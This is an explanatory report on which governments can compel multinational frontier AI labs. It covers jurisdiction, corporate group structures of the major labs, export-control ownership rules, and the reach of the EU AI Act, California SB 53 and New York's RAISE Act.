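# Which regulators can compel a frontier AI lab that operates in several countries

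## What it takes to compel a company that operates in several countries

Frontier labs are companies or corporate groups that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A typical lab has a parent company in one country, research staff in others, data centres in several more and customers almost everywhere. Many governments now have rules for these labs, but their ability to enforce those rules varies widely.

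Two events in 2026 show how much authorities' power over the same company can vary. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, and the company switched off both for all customers worldwide the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get access to Mythos 5 until September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). However, Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that part of the wait was spent agreeing on secure terms for access that Anthropic had already offered.

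Compelling a company means making it do what it would otherwise refuse to do, by making refusal worse for it than obedience. Much of what labs do for governments is not compelled in this sense. For instance, before launching Fable, Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, help attack the model's safeguards. Observers can learn very little from such cooperation about whether the government could have required it.

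### Companies, subsidiaries and model weights

Governments address their orders to legal persons. A legal person can own property, sign contracts, owe money and go to court in its own name. Human beings are legal persons, and so is a company once a state has registered it. The name of a big technology firm usually refers to a group of registered companies, and the group itself is often not a legal person.

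A parent company owns the shares of its subsidiary and so picks the subsidiary's directors. It does not own the subsidiary's bank account or office lease, and it ordinarily does not owe the subsidiary's debts. Legislators allowed this separation so that investors in a failed venture would lose only what they had put in, but it also created an unintended problem for regulators.

A regulator can compel a subsidiary through its parent much more easily than a parent through its subsidiary, because the parent controls the subsidiary. For example, a hypothetical lab might have a parent company in Delaware and a sales subsidiary in Dublin. If an Irish authority orders the Dublin company to hand over safety test results that only the parent holds, the Dublin directors can truthfully answer that they do not have the results and cannot make the parent send them. If a US authority orders the parent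 to change something in Dublin, the parent can replace the Dublin directors if they delay. A branch office that is not registered as a separate company is legally part of the parent, so this separation does not apply to it. Some laws also let regulators look past the separation between companies. The EU, for example, can treat a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single economic unit when it sets fines. But a regulator can do this only if its own statute or case law allows it.

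Most regulators of frontier AI ultimately care about the model weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Whoever has that file and enough computers can run the model. Customers of a closed model send text to a server and get text back without receiving the weights, so a lab can cut off users on every continent from a single office. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, and no order to the developer can recall the copies. The weights may also be stored in another company's data centre, in a different country from the engineers who know how to change them. It therefore matters a good deal which person or company a government can compel.

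### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, things and events. Lawyers divide it into the power to make rules, the power to judge and the power to enforce, because different legal rules govern each (Ryngaert 2021, *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*). The Restatement (Fourth), the American Law Institute's 2018 summary of US foreign relations law, is the usual starting point for these definitions and the subject of Ryngaert's commentary.

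Making rules for a company is the easy part of compelling it. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle 2024) sets out the Restatement's grounds on which a state may make rules. A state may regulate people, property and conduct inside its borders, conduct abroad that has a substantial effect inside them, and its own nationals, including companies, wherever they go. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, US nationals include businesses organised under US law and those with their principal place of business in the United States. Other grounds cover acts that harm a state's nationals, threats to its security and universal crimes such as piracy, but most AI rules can rest on territory, effects or nationality.

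The Restatement requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, whichever of these grounds the state relies on. Nobody has settled how weak that connection can be. Ryngaert doubts, for instance, that the United States can regulate a foreign deal merely because a US bank cleared the dollars. A lab could raise the same doubt about a country whose only tie to it is a server that relayed some traffic.

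Several states can have good grounds for jurisdiction over the same act, and courts have been slow to defer to other states. In 1988 the EU's Court of Justice declined to weigh foreign interests before applying EU competition rules to foreign wood-pulp producers. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to reinsurers based in the United Kingdom, although British regulators already supervised them. Ryngaert would like courts to weigh foreign interests more, but concedes that there is too little state practice to call this a duty under customary international law, and instead derives a softer duty from general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality.

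Criddle goes much further, arguing that a law that reaches abroad violates a foreign people's right to self-determination whenever it subjects them to norms they have not accepted. His examples include EU law on how Silicon Valley companies deploy AI. Defenders reply that such laws supply public goods, like competitive markets, that no single country would otherwise secure. Criddle presents his view as a challenge to conventional wisdom, so courts probably won't adopt it soon. His argument may matter more in politics, since a government that sees foreign rules as an intrusion has little reason to help enforce them.

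The power to judge is a state's authority to subject a person to its courts or tribunals. European courts generally hear claims against a company where it has its domicile. US courts require a company to have sufficient contacts with the country, and they hear claims of every kind against it only if it is "essentially at home" there. A state's courts can also judge a case under another state's rules. Ryngaert notes that a Dutch appeal court accepted a case against Shell and its Nigerian subsidiary over oil spills in Nigeria, and in 2021 considered Shell's liability under Nigerian law. The Restatement says customary international law puts almost no limit on the power to judge, apart from the immunities of states and officials. Ryngaert disagrees, but admits that the limits in US domestic law usually lead to the same result.

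A regulator's reach is most limited when it tries to enforce its rules. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) describes enforcement power as a country's ability to "induce or compel compliance or to punish noncompliance". A state may not send inspectors or police, freeze accounts or block services on another state's territory without the other state's consent, because every state claims the sole right to exercise official authority on its own soil. If French inspectors came to search an office in California without American consent, they would be intruding on US sovereignty, and the staff could turn them away.

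Ryngaert traces the limit to the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer and a Turkish collier collided on the high seas, killing eight Turks. When the steamer reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested and tried the French officer on watch, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice found no rule that stopped Turkey from applying its criminal law to a collision at sea, but it also held that a state may not exercise its power inside another state's territory without a rule permitting it. Turkey could hold the officer because he had come ashore. If he had sailed straight back to France, Turkish law would still have covered him, but Turkey could not have arrested him there without such a rule.

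A regulator may lack the power even to mail a demand for evidence to another country. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Compagnie De Saint-Gobain-Pont-a-Mousson* (1980), a US appeals court held that Congress had not authorized the Commission to mail subpoenas, which are orders to produce evidence backed by penalties, directly to people abroad. Judge Wilkey treated this as a question of American statute, read in the light of international law. Fines are also hard to enforce across borders. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of a man with no assets in the EU who ignores EU data-protection law and is fined 20 million euros. Even if the European authority is right about the law, it has to ask the United States for help to collect the money.

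Other states can help overcome this barrier. Their courts may enforce a foreign judgment, or their regulators may pass on a demand. Without such help, governments can still order a person or company inside their borders to act outside them, and they often do. In a 2019 case against Facebook Ireland, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts could order the company to remove unlawful material worldwide, so far as international law allows. Because that company was in Dublin, European authorities did not need to enforce anything in California.

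### Home, host and market states

These differences put countries in three positions relative to a lab. The home state is where the group's parent company is registered and managed. If the parent is registered in one country and managed from another, both may claim it as a national. A host state has a subsidiary, staff or data centres within its borders, but not the parent. A market state has customers. One country can be both host and market, and for most of the large American labs the United States is both the home state and the biggest market.

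The home state has a large advantage because it can reach the group's parent company, directors, main bank accounts and usually its engineers. A host state can reach whatever the group has put there, which may be a ten-person sales office or a research team the lab could not rebuild. A state that is only a market for the lab can do no more than threaten to cut it off from customers there.

A data centre and the company that runs it may answer to different governments. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. They estimate that US companies operate 18% of the projects but 48% by value of investment, though the estimate is rough because they could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. A country that pays for a data centre to gain independence may therefore find that the operator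 is a US company with obligations to the US government. Richardson and colleagues also caution that claiming jurisdiction does not guarantee control, which they say depends on enforcement power, company cooperation and existing international agreements.

### The working test

That caution can be turned into four questions to ask about any regulator and any lab.

1. Who receives the order? It has to be a particular legal person (or a human being, such as a director), and one whom the state can reach at home or with another state's help.
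2. What does that person control? A sales subsidiary can stop selling. It usually cannot retrain a model, open the weights to inspectors or answer for decisions its parent took.
3. What does that person, or the group behind it, lose by refusing? Money counts, and so do customers, staff, data centres, licences and the liberty of executives. The lab also has to believe that the government will go through with it.
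4. Can another government cancel the threat? It might forbid the company to obey, refuse to let the model leave the country, decline to help collect a fine, or threaten something worse against the regulator's own state.

Whether a lab complies depends mostly on whether refusing would cost it more than complying, and the fine is only part of that calculation. Suppose a country brings a lab $50 million in profit a year, and its regulator demands a change to the model that would cost the whole company $400 million a year. If the lab has nothing else in that country and no other state will collect the fine, refusing costs it at most $50 million a year, so it leaves. If the lab also had 300 hard-to-replace researchers there, leaving could cost more than complying, even under the same law.

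If a lab withdraws from a country, the regulator may still have achieved its aim. Withdrawal protects residents from an unsafe product, though those who liked the product lose access to it. But if the regulator wanted to change how the lab trains or safeguards its models everywhere, it has achieved nothing and lost its leverage over the lab.

The US directive of June 2026 meets every condition. It went to the parent company, which controlled access to both models and could not leave its home country's reach, and no foreign government could lift it.

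### The authorities involved

Eight authorities or countries come up again and again in disputes over frontier labs.

- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, meaning the companies that put such models on the EU market under their own names; it has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
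- The US Commerce Department runs export controls, which require government permission before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons, and its secretary signed the June letter to Anthropic, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) records.
- The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States and can demand documents and testimony.
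- California, where several of the leading labs have their headquarters, passed a law in 2025 that obliges large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- New York's legislature passed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in the same year.
- The United Kingdom tests models through its AI Security Institute by agreement with the labs, while its competition and data-protection regulators have legal powers to demand information.
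- China is home to several frontier labs of its own and vets generative AI services before companies offer them to the Chinese public.
- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires some foreign AI companies to appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the country who receives and answers the regulator's demands.

Applying the test to a real lab takes some legwork, roughly in this order:

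1. Map the group's companies, research sites and customers.
2. Check whether the country's AI rules cover the lab at all.
3. Choose which company in the group to hold responsible.
4. Get documents, testimony and access to the model.
5. Find out where the weights are and what control over that place is worth.
6. Order the lab to withhold, change or withdraw the model.
7. Collect a fine if it refuses.
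8. Deal with governments that give contrary orders or retaliate.
9. Where reach falls short, secure it in advance, for example by requiring a local subsidiary or sharing supervision with the home state.

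## Mapping a lab's companies, research sites and customers

A regulator needs a map of the lab's corporate group to work out who would receive its order and what that recipient controls. The map should show who controls the parent company, which company employs the researchers, which company signs contracts with customers, and which company decides when to release a model. No single public record covers all of this. For the American labs, most of it has to come from US securities filings, British and Irish company accounts, and the labs' own terms of service.

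### Public records and their gaps

Companies with shares on a US exchange publish an annual report, Form 10-K, which gives the parent's name and state of incorporation. Exhibit 21, attached to the report, lists subsidiaries, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets a company omit some if they would not be "significant" even when added together. The list also does not describe what each subsidiary does.

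A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time files a registration statement, usually Form S-1. This is the best source on who controls a lab, because investors want to know who can outvote them. It can take months to become public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, but did not file the public version until 26 October. These documents tend to treat the whole group as one company. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "we" means the parent and all its consolidated subsidiaries, so a sentence about what "we" do may not identify which company does it.

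British and Irish companies generally have to file accounts even when a foreign group owns all their shares. The accounts list directors, income, costs and sometimes staff numbers. A private British company has nine months after its financial year ends to file them, so the latest available figures are often well over a year old by the time new ones appear. British accounting rules also excuse many subsidiaries from disclosing transactions with the rest of their group, which are often what a regulator would most like to see.

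Terms of service name the company that contracts with users, usually by region. They are quick to check, but consumer and business products may have different terms, and neither set shows who runs the model. Privacy notices name the company responsible for personal data and, if that company has no EU office, its EU representative for data protection. The EU AI Act separately requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative. The representative must show its mandate to the AI Office on request, but the Act does not require anyone to publish it, so outsiders may not know who the representative is.

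### Alphabet and Google DeepMind

Google's parent, Alphabet Inc., is a Delaware corporation, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2025. Google (2026) stated in an August court filing that Alphabet owns XXVI Holdings Inc., which owns Google LLC. Alphabet's Exhibit 21 list, *Subsidiaries of the Registrant* (2026), includes those two subsidiaries and one other, Alphabet Capital US LLC, all of them Delaware companies. Someone who relied on this list would wrongly conclude that Alphabet had no companies in London or Dublin.

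Alphabet's British companies include DeepMind Technologies Limited, which does much of the group's AI research. It is part of the Google DeepMind division and a subsidiary of another British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited. DeepMind Technologies' *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describes a business that sells research and development to other companies in the group, which paid it £1,325 million that year. It has no employees of its own. Other Alphabet companies employ the researchers and charged it £1,011.9 million for staff and related costs, so most of the money it received went back to the group.

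This makes it hard to find out how many people work for DeepMind in Britain. CompTrack's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, which republishes data from the company register, lists "0 employees". That is correct for the company itself but leaves out the researchers employed by other companies. The forecasting firm FutureSearch notes that the company's accounts for 2019 to 2024 give no headcount, and estimates DeepMind's British workforce at roughly 1,000 to 2,000. Google's UK arm had 7,029 staff in 2024, down from 7,422 a year earlier, according to the London newspaper City AM. DeepMind Technologies does not name the companies that employ its researchers, so nobody can work out from these numbers how many of the 7,029 build AI models.

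The directors of DeepMind Technologies do not run DeepMind either. The 2024 accounts name two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, and CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited* lists managers who live in Ireland and the United States. A British authority might have to look abroad to question a director. FutureSearch notes that Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) identifies as Google DeepMind's chief, took over its daily operations in August 2026 and was reportedly moving to California.

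British authorities would also find little to seize. At the end of 2024, DeepMind Technologies owned furniture and fixtures worth £176,000. Its total assets were £687 million, of which other group companies owed it £459 million. DeepMind depends on Google LLC, which promised it financial support for at least another year. Britain matters to the group as a host state mainly because of the researchers in London, who are worth far more to Alphabet than anything on that balance sheet.

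In 2025, Google's terms listed Google Ireland Limited, in Dublin, as the provider of its consumer services in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Business customers of Google's cloud in the region generally contracted with a separate Dublin company, Google Cloud EMEA Limited. Consumers in Britain contracted with Google LLC, even though London has one of Google's main AI research sites.

Circular payments like DeepMind's could also complicate laws that apply to labs based on their size. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover companies based on features such as their annual spending on AI research. They think the usual alternative, a threshold for the computing used to train a model, misses small but capable models such as OpenAI's o1-mini. They may well be right, but to set a spending threshold,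 lawmakers would need to count spending across the whole group, with internal payments removed. Adding up the accounts of every Alphabet company would count much of DeepMind's research twice, once when DeepMind Technologies pays for staff and again when another group company pays DeepMind Technologies. Looking at one company alone could miss most of the research.

### Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX

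Microsoft Corporation is incorporated in Washington State and managed from Redmond. It develops its own models and also sells OpenAI's through its cloud service, so a European business can use an OpenAI model without a contract with OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's main company after a reorganisation in October 2025, a stake that does not make OpenAI a Microsoft subsidiary.

The same reorganisation put OpenAI's business into OpenAI Group PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints those directors. For a regulator, the foundation's power to appoint them probably matters more than public benefit status, which only changes what directors have to consider. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's status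 as a public benefit corporation a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation, which may be true for investors.

Anthropic, PBC is also a Delaware company, with its head office in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how control is split between a trust and the founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as letting the founders run the company indefinitely and, together with the employees, overrule the trust. Public investors bought $81 billion of shares in November, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*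 (2026), but they cannot outvote the founders.

SpaceX became the parent of a frontier lab in February 2026, when it acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, by merger. xAI had acquired the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX, whose legal name is Space Exploration Technologies Corp., is a Texas company. Musk held 85.1% of its votes before its share offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Axios also reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. A map limited to parents and subsidiaries would not show that one lab relies on a rival's computers.

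| Group | Parent | Main research sites | EU contracting company | Who releases the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Alphabet Inc. (Delaware) | California, London | Google Ireland Limited | Google LLC |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Corporation (Washington State) | Redmond, California, London | Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Microsoft Corporation |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC (Delaware), under the OpenAI Foundation | San Francisco, London | OpenAI Ireland Limited | OpenAI's US companies |
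| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC (Delaware) | San Francisco, London | Anthropic Ireland, Limited | Anthropic, PBC |
| SpaceX/xAI | Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (Texas) | San Francisco Bay Area | X Internet Unlimited Company, for Grok inside X | xAI, within SpaceX |

The contracting companies are those the groups used for most European customers in 2025, and all five are Irish. The last column is partly inferred, because labs announce models under a brand name and rarely say which company approved the release.

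### Contracting companies, research sites and control of the model

The company named in the terms of service does not necessarily run the model, as Anthropic's Irish company shows. Anthropic has a real presence in Dublin, and in March 2026 it planned another 200 jobs there in sales, engineering and finance, according to IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026). A spokesman told the Business Post that the company hoped Ireland would be its lead establishment in the EU (*Anthropic follows rival OpenAI with Irish operation*). But after the US directive in June, the parent in San Francisco switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even for customers whose contracts were with the Irish company. An Irish regulator could have ordered the Irish company to stop selling the models, but that company is much less likely to have been able to switch them back on.

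The contracting company can still be a good target. It receives money from European customers, and a regulator in Dublin can take action against it without foreign help.

The company that runs a research site doesn't necessarily own the models built there. People in London contributed a great deal to Gemini, Google's main model family, but DeepMind Technologies does its research under contract for other Alphabet companies, and the customer usually ends up owning the results of such contracts. DeepMind Technologies' balance sheet lists no intangible assets except £1.2 million of goodwill, but that doesn't settle who owns Gemini. The company writes off research costs as it incurs them, so a model would not appear there even if the company owned it. A regulator would have to see the contracts between the group's companies to be sure.

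The people able to change a model may not work for the company that owns it. Researchers in London, for example, might have the passwords and skills to alter a model that a Delaware company owns, in which case an order to them could have some effect. The regulator would need to find out who can access the weights and who can approve a release, neither of which appears in company accounts.

### Ownership tests for groups that cross rival blocs

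The labs in the table all have American parent companies, but many of their customers belong to corporate groups whose nationality is harder to determine. The US government wants to keep some advanced technology away from Chinese companies, so when a Chinese company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, the government and the labs have to decide whether that subsidiary counts as Singaporean or Chinese.

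A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is a Singaporean customer if the test is where the customer is registered. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military. That list mainly restricts what the Defense Department buys, and export-control law did not stop the labs from serving the subsidiaries. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong but bans distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's outputs. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections.

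Anthropic uses a stricter test. In September 2025 it barred customers that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those customers operate. This is a company policy, so Anthropic can change it, and it works only if Anthropic knows who its customers are. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic told a US Senate committee in mid-2026 that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Anthropic's Claude model.

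In the same month, on 30 September 2025, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), published its own ownership test, called the affiliates rule. The bureau keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. Previously, the restrictions covered a listed company's subsidiary only if the bureau listed the subsidiary too. Under the new rule, they apply automatically to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%.

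Kharon, a sanctions-research firm, gives an example in which listed company A owns 35% of company C and listed company B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so the restrictions cover C. If C then owns 50% of company D, the restrictions cover D too, because C now counts as a restricted company. The percentages are not multiplied down the chain, so it doesn't matter that A and B have a combined economic interest of only 25% in D. Restrictions pass only from owner to subsidiary, so listing a subsidiary does not restrict its parent.

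The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. During the suspension, exporters don't have to treat a subsidiary as restricted merely because of who owns it, but the older law still forbids using a subsidiary as a front for a listed company.

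In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computers in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It took effect on 19 November. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, but exempts qualifying buyers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

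Suppose a Chinese company is on the 1260H list but not on any list the affiliates rule uses, and it wholly owns a Singapore subsidiary. Google or OpenAI might serve the subsidiary, but Anthropic would refuse. Even if the affiliates rule were not suspended, it would not cover the subsidiary. The November rule, however, would treat the subsidiary as Chinese if it rented a significant amount of computing power from a data centre in Malaysia.

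Companies can plan around each of these tests fairly easily. The Atlantic Council cites the Israeli spyware company QuaDream, which set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. A group can also move its headquarters, although governments may disregard the move, as China did when it reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that had relocated to Singapore. And a company can control another without owning half of it. Anthropic's Class F share, for instance, carries votes but no right to profits. If a listed company held a similar share in a Singapore start-up, a test based only on economic ownership would not count it.

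The affiliates rule makes the seller resolve some of this uncertainty. Once the rule takes effect, an exporter that knows listed parties own part of a foreign customer will have to find out how much they own, and will need a licence if it can't. Kharon adds that large minority stakes will also call for extra checks. American sellers will therefore have a reason to map their customers as carefully as a regulator would map a lab, though many of those customers will be in countries where ownership records are poor or closed to the public.

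## Checking whether a country's AI rules cover the lab

After mapping a lab, a regulator has to check whether its own law covers the lab. A law's scope test determines which companies and acts it covers. Most scope tests depend on an event, such as a sale, a training run or a merger, and a link between that event and the regulator's territory. The exact wording matters because one law can cover conduct that another law with the same purpose does not.

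### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of Inflection, a Californian AI start-up, along with most of its staff. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models, but bought none of its shares. British, EU and German merger authorities each had to decide whether they could review the deal.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that it could review the Inflection deal. British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and the authority concluded that a team, its know-how and a licence could together make up an enterprise. The deal also had to be big enough. Inflection's British sales were tiny, but a deal also qualifies if the two businesses together supply at least a quarter of some kind of product or service in the UK, and the authority has a lot of freedom in defining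 that product or service. It then cleared the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition.

The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection's turnover was below the EU's thresholds. The Commission therefore needed member states to refer the case to it, and seven did. Then the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that member states cannot refer a merger they have no power to review themselves. The seven withdrew their requests and the Commission dropped the case. That November, Germany's Federal Cartel Office also concluded that it could not review the deal. It accepted that hiring a team could be a merger, but found that Inflection had not had substantial operations in Germany.

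The three authorities agreed about what Microsoft had done. They differed because their laws required different amounts of local business from the start-up, which had very little anywhere.

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 2(1), the EU AI Act covers AI systems in more situations than it covers AI models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot with its interface, tools and permissions. The Act covers a system if its provider places it on the EU market or puts it into service there, or if the organisation using it (the "deployer") is in the EU. It also covers a system run entirely abroad if someone uses the output in the EU. It covers a general-purpose model only if the provider places the model on the EU market. In both cases, the provider's location is irrelevant.

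The output test for systems could reach very far. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the example of a single piece of AI-generated content that is made in the United States, India or China and shared on social media in the EU. That could be enough to bring the original provider under the Act. The Commission has advised in guidelines on the Act's transparency rules that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not be enough by itself, but it is unclear what a provider must do to show that a use was unauthorised.

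The narrower test for models usually matters more for frontier labs, because the Act's main safety duties fall on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. These providers must assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as major accidents. Showing that a lab's chatbot output reached Germany is not enough to show that the lab owes those duties.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the model test. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the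 provider must notify the Commission, sometimes before training ends.

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. A lab can do this through an app, a chatbot, a download, a cloud service or an interface for other companies' software. The guidelines also count using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

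The test applies to each model separately, so the Act can cover some of a lab's models but not others. Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while newer ones had to comply from the start. A company that modifies another lab's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

A lab outside the EU can try to avoid being covered by the EU's AI rules. Suppose a lab in Texas licenses a model only to a company in Toronto, which builds a tutoring app on it and sells the app in Spain. The Commission would normally treat the lab as the provider of a model on the EU market. But if the lab had clearly excluded the EU, the Toronto company would become the provider and would be responsible for a model that it did not train and may not be able to inspect.

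Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* describes this exclusion as a possible safe harbour, but notes that the Commission has not explained how a lab should declare it. A sentence in the terms of use may not be enough, as Slaughter and May point out that other Commission guidance on the Act casts doubt on such restrictions. A lab that banned European use in its terms while taking payments from European customers would have a particularly weak case.

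Staying out of Europe also has a commercial cost, and running a separate version of a model there can take a lot of computing power. Slaughter and May expect some providers to delay or withhold features in Europe and others to change their products worldwide. Anthropic has already applied its text watermarks worldwide, a change it linked to the Act.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, even if they never sell it. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must follow the safety frameworks they publish. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about new models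 and report serious incidents.

Because the revenue test counts affiliates, Alphabet could not avoid the heavier duties by citing only DeepMind Technologies' accounts. Group revenue is also easier to establish than research spending. But a revenue test can miss a lab that spends investors' money and sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without releasing a product.

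California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has no clause limiting it to developers with an office or customers in the state. That makes little difference to Anthropic or OpenAI, which have their headquarters in San Francisco. If California tried to apply the law to a lab in Hangzhou, the lab could object that the US Constitution requires a real connection with the state, and the outcome would probably depend on how much business the lab did in California. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

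New York's RAISE Act originally measured a developer's size by its spending on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version largely follows California's SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, whereas SB 53 doesn't specify a required link to California. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless federal challenges to state AI laws stop it first.

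Computing thresholds can miss small but capable models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned, and distillation adds to the problem. The EU guidelines do not count the original model's training towards a distilled model's total, as Slaughter and May note, so the distilled model may fall below the threshold even if it has learned much of what the original can do. Regulators also depend on the labs for the figures. An open letter from civil-society groups to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, asks the EU to build its own capacity to check the computing power that labs report.

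### The UK and China

The UK has no statute specifically for frontier models. Its data-protection law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain or monitor their behaviour, and its Online Safety Act covers social networks and search services with links to the country. In January 2026, the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Act into sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Ofcom could investigate X, where people shared the images, but it said the Act did not allow it to investigate the standalone Grok service for creating them. Ministers then promised to bring all chatbots under the law.

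China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including services from abroad. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Slaughter and May count China among the countries that regulate AI less strictly than the EU, which seems right for research but more doubtful for public chatbots.

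| Law | What triggers coverage | Link to the territory | Models used only inside the lab | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | Placing the model on the market | EU market | Disputed | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systems | Selling, supplying or using the system, or using its output | Market, user or output in the EU | Disputed | In stages since 2025 |
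| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in group revenue | None stated | Covered expressly for large developers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California | Model developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | Largely follows California | January 2027 |
| China's generative AI rules | Offering a service to the public | Public in mainland China | Exempt | August 2023 |

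### Models used only inside the lab

Labs often use a model for months before they release it, and may never release it. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is particularly concerned about labs using unreleased models to design and train more capable ones. A law that applies only from release would not cover any of this internal use.

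California's law expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. The EU AI Act has no equivalent sentence, but Pistillo finds four ways Article 2(1) might still cover an internal system.

1. The lab may have put the system into service, because the Act's definition of that phrase includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
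2. It may have placed the system on the market, if that includes making it available in the EU for use in the lab's own business.
3. The lab, or its staff in the EU, may count as deployers of the system.
4. People in the EU may use the system's output, for example when a system running in California sends code to engineers in Dublin.

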